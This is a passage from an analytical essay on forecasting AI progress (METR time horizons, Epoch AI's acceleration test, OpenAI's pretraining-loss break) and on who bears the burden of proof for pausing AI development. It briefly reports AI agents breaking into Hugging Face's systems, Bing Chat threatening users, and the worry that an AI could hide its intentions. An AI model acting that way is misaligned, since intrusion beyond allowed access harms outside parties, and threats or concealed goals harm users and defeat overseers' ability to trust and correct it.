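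The answer was that AI agents could already do almost all the mental work that people do, weighted by the time people spend on it, or would be able to after a few more of METR's doublings. The sceptic asked why METR's results implied that anyone was close to having the ideas needed to automate scientific discovery. The rule about trends doesn't settle this, because a trend in task length supports a presumption only about future task length. Anyone who claims that the ability to do longer tasks will lead to automated science has to defend that link separately.

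### METR's time horizons

METR takes its tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score all of them. David Rein, a METR researcher, described their range in Daniel Filan's interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Judging from a list of file names which file is most likely to hold a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a small table of data takes minutes. At the upper end, machine learning engineers need about eight hours to repair a neural network after someone has scrambled the numbers it uses to represent words.

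METR measures how long a task takes people by paying skilled professionals to attempt it. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one very slow person does not dominate the result. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve that gives the 50% time horizon.

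The people METR pays to do its tasks start without prior context, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An experienced employee who knew the project might need much less time. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

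In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year, which is about 3.3 when *d* is seven. Halving the doubling time to 3.5 months squares the yearly factor, to about 11.

The estimated doubling time depends on the start date chosen for the trend. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated its estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the doubling times below, and the yearly growth follows from them.

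| Trend measured from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, old and new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold for both |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold and 17-fold |

(METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the trend from 2019 combines old and new estimates. Its 196 days is nearer to six and a half months than to seven.)

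The new tasks alone changed the rate. When METR added them, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though the models were the same. METR concluded that the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

These differences compound quickly. In March 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. If it grew 3.6-fold a year, the horizon would reach about 160 hours after two years, or four working weeks. At 17-fold a year, it would reach about 3,500 hours, or well over a year and a half of work. A forecaster using either rate could say that they were simply assuming the trend would continue.

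### How far the measurements can be trusted

METR's estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting the failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and change the doubling time.

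In March, METR (2026) examined its other choices and regarded the selection of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When it left out the public tasks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Fitting other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Better performance can also lower the estimate. If Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which it did not, its estimated horizon would have dropped to 9 hours, because the fitted curve would have become steeper.

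A doubling of the time horizon also represents more progress at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the data determine how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer, and found that they hardly become harder between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the speed-up in those years may come from the scale. The scale cannot be the whole explanation, because METR's estimates rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, both above the easy stretch.

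Some critics think that the slowdown has already started. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed. METR objects to fitting such curves because the left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so when only that half is visible, tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. Later measurements are weak evidence against Ge and colleagues. METR's estimates rose from about three and a half hours for GPT-5 to about five for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6. The larger jump came last, but the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone ran from under 3 hours to just over 12.

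With intervals that wide, several curves fit the data, as the reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* concludes. The reanalysis also finds that METR overstates horizons at 80% success roughly tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. Correcting this error lowers the whole curve without changing its slope, so forecast dates move by no more than about a year.

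The measure is also reaching its ceiling. In January METR had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on five of them. In May it began to warn that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. This weakens the trend as a default forecast. If METR's estimates level off, the cause could be slower progress in the models or a shortage of long tasks, and a forecaster who says the curve has continued past 16 hours has little reliable data to support the claim.

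### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The choice of start date would matter less if there were a rigorous way to decide whether a trend had changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tries to provide one. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI ability, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. A curve that merely follows past fluctuations does badly on this test, because it is judged on data that were not used to fit it.

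Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady exponential growth would not have counted as acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

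The fourth measure, an index based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for these conditions. The index also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which might be too little to reveal an acceleration.

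That exception matters because the three other measures are less independent than they look. All of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer. This makes those subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries problems and software rewards its successes. If companies concentrate their training on these subjects, the trends in all three measures will change together, even if the pace of progress elsewhere stays the same.

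The method behind the index, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), assumes nothing about how ability grows over time, so no such assumption produced the bend. But a point on the index is a statistical unit, and nobody has shown that one point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company and observes that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year, but had one of about the same size, roughly a doubling of the slope, in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that helped with the company's research. nostalgebraist asks why it could not have come from the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's had a year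 earlier. If each company sped up only once, that would imply a steeper but still straight trend for the industry rather than continuing acceleration.

### The dispute over pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Companies normally keep these figures secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for using this measure to compare AI companies' models and in shared safety standards.

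Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as confirmation that pre-training was still yielding improvements. Two days later METR went further. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), with their colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. Before February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Because the loss is an average of logarithms, this means that the typical probability a model gave to the piece of code that actually came next had been rising by about 2% a year, and then rose by about 17% a year.

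METR later widened its estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Even the low figure is a large change, and people disagreed about the cause.

One explanation is that AI had begun to speed up the research behind new models. Amodei cited this process when he called for a slowdown, and if it caused the break, the fall might continue or steepen. But the timing fits this explanation poorly. If a very large training run takes three or four months, as outsiders estimate, then a model released in February or March 2026 rests on research from 2025. Rein put the horizon of the best public models at about two hours in September 2025. OpenAI may have had stronger systems internally, but someone who favours this explanation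 has to show that systems of roughly that ability could speed up pretraining research several-fold. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki himself thinks a burst of discoveries in training methods, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, offered a duller explanation. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research in one go, and then used computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. gw did not claim to know that this was true, but called it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thought METR wrong to leave it out.

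The older figures fit gw's account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thezvi pointed out that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If that flat stretch was a delay, comparing it with the fall that followed exaggerates the change. On METR's fitted lines, the loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year from the start of 2024 to November 2026, which is two to three times the old rate and well below seven times.

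The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Toby Ord raised this possibility, and thezvi doubted it but noted that OpenAI had used only a small amount of test data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts, with GPT-4o. The newer one cuts text into fewer, longer pieces, which are harder to predict. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, its models from 2024 and 2025 look worse next to GPT-4 than they were. That would flatten the line before the break and inflate the ratio, but it would not produce the fall in 2026. The choice of test data might produce that fall, because OpenAI measured prediction of code, and a company that put more code into its training data could improve its score without improving equally at anything else.

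These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation of the break | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| AI is speeding up research | The fast fall continues or steepens, and appears at other companies that use AI in the same way |
| Delayed human research arrived at once | The fall slows when the backlog runs out, and companies that had no delay show a smaller break |
| Measurement artefact | The break shrinks on other text, or when every model uses the same tokenizer |

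On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which allowed a comparison with OpenAI's. METR judged that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. It thought part of the difference might be that OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. This is what gw's account predicts for a company without a backlog. It does not rule out AI-driven research as a cause, since some speed-up seems to remain at Anthropic. The two companies also used different test data, so nobody can compare the sizes of the breaks directly.

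Meanwhile, the broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, showed no break in early 2026. METR proposes a reason in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Both indices let a model write at length, so progress in using longer answers can raise the scores while the loss hardly moves. For example, Lorica notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

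If METR's hypothesis is right, OpenAI made its gains before 2026 mostly through reinforcement learning and its more recent gains increasingly through pretraining, and the total rate changed less than either part. Similarly, Kaplan concluded from Anthropic's experience that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, because large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased ability with almost no change in loss. A sevenfold speed-up in pretraining loss therefore gives forecasters evidence about one ingredient of progress, but no reason to expect a sevenfold speed-up in what models can do.

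### Choosing the null hypothesis

In statistics, a null hypothesis is the claim that stands unless the data count strongly enough against it. Whoever chooses it therefore decides who has to supply the evidence, as gw's phrase makes explicit. If the null hypothesis for the 13 data points is delayed human research, people who think that AI is accelerating research have to find evidence that delay cannot explain. If the null hypothesis for the same points is that the new slope will continue, people who think it is a one-off have to show that the backlog is running out.

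The phrase "the trend continues" leaves this choice unstated, and it means nothing until the forecaster says which measure they are using, where the trend starts and what kind of curve it follows. In November 2026 each of these forecasts extended a real trend: that OpenAI's loss would fall by 0.156 a year, that it would return to 0.022, that the Epoch Capabilities Index would keep rising in a straight line, and that time horizons would grow 3.6-fold or 17-fold. A sceptic's forecast of 3.6-fold growth in time horizons would be a sharp slowdown if the trend starts in 2024, but no change if it starts in 2019.

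dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, made the point with pictures. The source was a graph of Anthropic's models from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. dprkay redrew it without trend lines, with public models only and with only the company's largest models, and the versions suggested different stories. In one, a jump between model families, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the data quite well.

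The rule still works well when every reasonable choice of start date and tasks gives a similar answer. In METR's data, every start date and both sets of tasks give growth of at least 3.6-fold a year, so a forecaster who predicts 1.5-fold growth next year is predicting a break from the trend whichever is used, and should name a cause. Between 3.6-fold and 17-fold, the data don't support a single default, and people on both sides have to argue for their choice.

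### What could cause a slowdown

Sceptics who accept the burden of proof usually argue that AI developers will run short of some input. The evidence for a shortage is much stronger for some inputs than for others.

A shortage of data is the oldest of the proposed reasons to expect a slowdown. Models learn from text that people have written, and the supply is limited. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much recent progress came from better data. They paired publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years, trained small models on the pairings and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If data stopped improving, developers would lose the larger of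 these two sources of progress.

But companies can keep improving their collections after they have gathered all the text there is, because some of the gains Patel and Han measured came from better selection and filtering. Patel and Han's largest models used less than a millionth of the computation that went into GPT-4, and the balance may differ at full scale. OpenAI's loss curve also shows the risk of declaring a limit too soon. Two years of nearly flat results up to the end of 2025 looked like good evidence that pretraining had reached one, but then the loss fell faster than at any other time in the series.

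A more precise forecast of a slowdown is based on reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computation that goes into a model, a company can increase that amount almost a hundredfold while less than doubling the total. Once it uses half, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than five. If the faster growth since 2024 came from this rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, it should end when the expansion does, and some forecasters expected a return to the seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027. This argument meets the burden of proof better than most arguments for a slowdown because it includes a cause and a date. Its weakness is that it treats the other sources of progress as fixed, and pretraining began to improve faster in the same period when gains from reinforcement learning were expected to slow.

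Money and energy limit how far computing power can grow. The computation used to train leading models has grown three- to fourfold a year. Four more years at 3.5-fold would multiply it by 150. Even if chips became ten times as efficient in that time, a one-gigawatt data centre would have to be replaced by 15 gigawatts of capacity, more than New York City uses at its peak. Extending the growth past 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. This makes a strong case that computing power cannot keep growing at this rate for long. But it doesn't settle when the growth will slow, just as the size of atoms didn't in 1995, and better methods can make up for some of the missing computation.

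The cost of running models is a separate matter. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, so benchmark scores can misrepresent what a user gets per dollar. Ord has argued that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as people do. If each further gain in task length requires a larger increase in spending, horizons could keep rising on METR's chart while fewer and fewer people could afford to run models on the longest tasks. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes this account. A reader of that reply proposed checking whether the cost of completing METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon. The price of a fixed level of ability has also been falling, so what is expensive today may soon be cheap. High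 costs would then delay the use of new abilities more than their arrival.

The limit set by experiment time applies most directly to the claim that AI will speed up AI research. An agent can write code in minutes, but the experiment must run on scarce chips, and the largest training runs take months. The slowest part limits the speed of the whole, as in Thorstad's example of the algorithm. Some evidence suggests that people still do the slow part. METR (2026) compared agents and people on research problems at equal cost. Agents do better on small budgets and people do better on large ones, because extra spending on agents stops improving their results sooner.

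METR expects that to change at some point. When it does, there will no longer be a budget at which people overtake agents. If this holds across all of leading AI research, that research would count as automated under many companies' definitions. A sceptic who relies on this bottleneck can therefore say in advance what evidence would prove them wrong, which few people on either side of the argument about trends have done.

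## The view that advocates of a pause must make the case

On this view, development should continue until those who want a pause show that a pause is necessary and would work. Even perfect evidence that AI is improving quickly would not show that governments should stop it. Companies may develop most new technologies without asking permission, and a pause would ban work that is now legal and delay any benefits.

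The AI researcher Nora Belrose explicitly argued in a September 2023 essay that the burden of proof is on those who want a moratorium, because societies do not pause most new technologies. She wrote that they should ask for one only if its benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh its costs. Belrose thus sets a standard of proof as well as assigning the burden. Her standard is stricter than a civil court's, which a pause would meet if it would probably do slightly more good than harm.

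Her presumption fits most software but not medicines or airliners, which regulators must approve before anyone can sell them. A person who thinks AI is more like a medicine will reject the presumption from the start.

### Belrose's two claims

Belrose argues that governments will probably never establish a global pause that achieves what its advocates want. Belrose separately argues that such a pause would do net harm even if governments established one, because the institutions enforcing it would increase the risk of permanent global tyranny.

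The low odds of a global pause are not enough to argue against trying for one, because a failed campaign that changed nothing would have wasted only its supporters' time. Belrose must also show that the campaign would produce something worse than no pause, and most of her essay argues for this. She expects some Western countries to adopt a pause that restricts AI software but not the development of better chips, and she gives three ways such a pause could backfire.

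A pause could weaken alignment research, which depends on trying ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong. A pause in 2023 would have confined researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and Belrose thinks they achieved little.

A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in AI ability. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause, and developers could use the whole improvement as soon as the pause ended. This is called a hardware overhang. Research could also move underground or to countries with looser rules.

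The argument about alignment research is weaker now than in 2023. Researchers limited to the models of late 2026 would still have far more capable systems to study than they had in 2023, which is partly why Amodei changed his mind about the value of extra time. The overhang argument depends on the length of the pause. At Belrose's rate, six months of progress would make chips only about 15% better value, though companies could also stockpile them. Her point about looser rules elsewhere applies to any pause that leaves out a major country.

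### Pauses that never end

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) considers what happens if a pause does not end on time. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Governments might do this deliberately or without planning to. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany adopted a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. In the United States, companies may legally build nuclear plants, but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements.

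Barnett thought an AI pause would tend to continue by default. Many people worry that an AI could hide its intentions, and nobody knows how to prove that it isn't doing so. If a pause ends only when developers can prove this, it might last for decades or even centuries. The growing overhang would also make governments more nervous about ending it. Advocates therefore have good reason to say in advance what would end a pause, and to choose a standard developers could meet, such as a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

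The historical record is more mixed than the German example suggests. Barnett lists three moratoria that ended quickly: on recombinant DNA research in 1974, on some genetic screening in 2013, and on experiments that make viruses more dangerous in 2014. He contrasts these with the bans on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and the editing of inheritable genes, which have lasted. But many people think those bans should last, so a ban's survival doesn't show that it was a mistake.

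Barnett worried more about enforcement. He estimated that developers might eventually train human-level AI with an amount of computation that cost about $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years, so even an international ban that made chips eleven times as expensive would lose its effect within about a decade. Better methods, which people can discover in small experiments, further reduce the computation needed. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

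A commenter replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. That figure shows that many people live under such governments, but not that one government could rule every country. The commenter's reply also exposes a tension between Belrose's two claims, because the stronger the incentives for countries to break a global pause, the less likely it is to last long enough to produce a tyranny.

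Barnett allowed exceptions to his presumption in favour of innovation. He wrote that he would prefer a global police state to an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent. But in 2023 he thought advocates of a pause had not met the burden of proof, because their arguments were abstract and had little to do with how real AI systems behaved.

### The chain of claims a pause needs

An advocate of a pause must show that AI is progressing fast, that this is dangerous, that governments can enforce a pause, and that people will use the time to make AI safer. If someone gives each of these claims a probability of 70%, and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. A person can therefore find every step of the argument likely and still think that the whole argument probably fails.

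But the claims are probably not independent. Fast progress makes danger more likely because people have less time to notice and correct mistakes, and visible danger gives governments a stronger reason to enforce a pause. If fast progress has a probability of 70%, and each later claim has a probability of 85% when the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four hold is 43%. One claim can also make another less likely. If progress is fast because training is becoming cheaper, more people can train powerful models in secret, which makes a pause harder to enforce. Depending on how the claims are related, the probability that four claims at 70% each are all true can be anywhere from 0% to 70%.

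The same arithmetic weakens the case against a pause, because almost any forecast looks doubtful once someone divides it into enough steps. Belrose's overhang argument requires that a pause leaves out hardware, lasts for years, ends suddenly and leads to a jump that people cannot control. If each of these four conditions has a 70% probability, multiplying them also gives 24%.

An error in some steps of the argument also does more harm than an error in others. A pause blocks little of value if progress turns out to be slow, but a great deal if AI is improving fast and is safe. If enforcement fails, careful developers stop while careless ones catch up. Advocates therefore most need good evidence that AI is dangerous and that a pause can be enforced.

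The evidence of danger is better than it was in 2023. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Pachocki as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". It also reports that OpenAI paused some of its own development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. This evidence partly answers Barnett's complaint because it concerns real systems, although a break-in is far less serious than a global catastrophe.

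Enforcement is more doubtful. China dismissed the September proposals as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026). Arbel and Tokson reject the idea that the United States and China are in a race worth running in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026). If they are right, a country that slows down alone gives up less than most governments fear.

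The longer safety research takes, the more enforcement a pause needs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States might be enough. If the research took only one year, a single country could perhaps manage the pause alone. An advocate who says it will take decades strengthens the case that a pause is needed, but also implies that the pause will be harder to sustain.

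Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without letting China win. Because this plan doesn't assume that enforcement will work, its advocate has to show only that an agreement is likely enough to justify the attempt. Belrose's objection about careless developers would still apply during the talks.

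People who make milder proposals have less to prove. Dean Ball, who signed the July statement by AI company employees, said that the slowdown he had in mind was temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it was then, according to a quotation in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. In Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, writers from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed an even milder step, "low-regret" preparations for a possible slowdown, chosen to do little harm if the risks prove overblown. Someone who proposes only to prepare does not have to show that China would cooperate.

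### Replies to the September 2026 call

Industry opponents answered Amodei's call within days. On 15 September, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told a conference in San Francisco that the industry needed no new laws or regulations (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He also called the choice between speed and safety a "false choice" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

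Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar case online the same day. He wrote that companies have a strong incentive to align their models because people will not want AI agents that fail to do what they ask. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he also cited companies' "significant liability" for harm. Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, for several months over safety and security, without asking its competitors to do the same.

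Huang and Zuckerberg both accept that an unsafe product should wait, but they reject the idea that companies need to slow down together or under new laws. Zuckerberg's argument works well for faults that customers notice, but less well for harm to other people. Hugging Face, for example, had not chosen the models that broke into its systems. Liability gives companies a reason to protect outsiders too, but a company cannot fully pay for damage that exceeds its assets. The delay to Muse shows that Meta will hold back a product, but that is easier than holding back the training of stronger models while rivals continue.

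Amodei, speaking at the same conference as Huang, suggested that people would lose less from slower progress than it seems. He said companies were using perhaps only 5% or 10% of the value AI could already provide, so they could still gain more from it even if it stopped improving.

Other critics questioned the motives of the people calling for a slowdown. The Chinese news report *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (母, 2026) describes the investor Michael Burry's argument that large language models would never become AGI, so there was nothing to slow down. He said a slowdown would protect leading companies from competitors that were catching up. He also said that talk of dangerously powerful AI was useful hype for companies preparing to go public, and gave them an excuse if their growth slowed and their share sales were postponed.

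Amodei had acknowledged in his essay that Anthropic's support for regulation drew accusations of hype and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. The charge is plausible, because a rule that locks in the current ranking of the leading companies benefits those at the top. But neither selling shares nor postponing the sale could count as evidence against Burry's version, since he could call a company's warnings hype if it sells and an excuse if it postpones.

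Opponents of a slowdown have interests as well. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, notes that Zuckerberg's company is trying to catch up with its competitors and that Nvidia sells the chips everyone in the race buys. Interests on both sides are a good reason not to take either side's word, but they cannot show whether a pause is necessary, and they don't change who bears the burden of proof.

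### Bostrom and the lives lost to delay

If advanced AI could cure diseases, some people it might have saved would die during a pause. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) bases its argument on these deaths. Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery for a patient with a fatal heart condition, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. He chooses this comparison because about 170,000 people already die every day, or about 62 million a year.

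His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If building it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy as long as

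(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The question for a pause, however, is when to build superintelligence. Waiting allows safety research to lower the risk, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, which gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying in a year. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe, *x*, falls by more than about 2.5% × (1 − *x*) − 0.07% in that year. When the risk is 20%, it has to fall by about 1.9 percentage points.

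The table gives the best delay on these assumptions. The columns show how much of the remaining risk safety research removes each year.

| Risk of catastrophe at the start | 1% removed each year | 10% removed each year | 50% removed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2½ years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4½ years |

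A shorter wait can be better when safety research is either very slow or very fast. If research achieves almost nothing, the delay causes deaths for little benefit, and if it works quickly, little risk soon remains. An advocate of a long pause therefore has to show that the risk is high and that researchers would reduce it at a useful but moderate rate.

The row for a 50% risk also shows how much the result depends on the model's values. If research removes only 1% of that risk each year, the best choice in the model is to immediately accept an even chance of killing everyone. Bostrom has since explained that the simple model shows what would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. His more elaborate versions allow for other values, and the best delay becomes longer if, for example, people care less about years in the distant future.

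Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. Häggström objects to this in *Full speed ahead* and calls rushing ahead in the present circumstances abhorrent. If future generations count, extinction is a far greater loss and delay a comparatively small one. As Barnett notes, Bostrom argued two decades earlier that a utilitarian who counts those generations could justify a delay of over ten million years if it reduced the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct approach. When he posted the paper online, he also advised readers not to fixate on the numbers.

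Only people who expect rapid progress can use Bostrom's argument, because the deaths count against pausing only if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon and quickly produce cures. Burry, who thinks that language models will never become AGI, cannot use it. Bostrom also does not oppose every pause. In many of the cases he considers, he favours moving quickly until developers can build AGI, then pausing briefly before they fully deploy it. He warns, as Belrose did, that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

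### The demand for evidence-based policy

In legislatures, this view of the burden of proof usually appears as a demand for "evidence-based policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep to existing rules until researchers understood how much more risk AI posed than ordinary computer systems. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, argued that governments should hold evidence of risk to a high standard before adopting "highly committal" policies.

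Belrose set a high standard for a moratorium, and some of these critics applied a similar standard to much milder measures. Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study or have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before exploding on its tenth launch. Companies also decide what outsiders learn. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.

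Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues conclude that a government that wants evidence should first make rules that produce it. They list 15 measures, such as registering advanced models, requiring independent risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

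The historical comparison is selective. Casper and colleagues cite tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and in all four the danger turned out to be real. A fair test would include alarms that proved exaggerated. Barnett gives the example of Bertrand Russell. After the Second World War, Russell thought nuclear annihilation was so likely that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with a nuclear strike unless it accepted a world government. Acting on that belief could have caused the war he feared. Scientists also paused recombinant DNA research in 1974, soon resumed it, and later used it to make medicines.

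Even a complete list would reveal little about whether AI is dangerous. Companies have an interest in asking for more evidence whether or not their products are harmful. If they are equally likely to ask in both cases, the request should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. Tobacco is also a poor comparison because by 1965 researchers had studied large numbers of smokers who had already fallen ill, whereas the worst fears about AI concern systems that do not yet exist. The ozone layer is a closer comparison, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it. Several heads of AI companies also asked for a slowdown in September 2026, which tobacco executives did not do in 1965.

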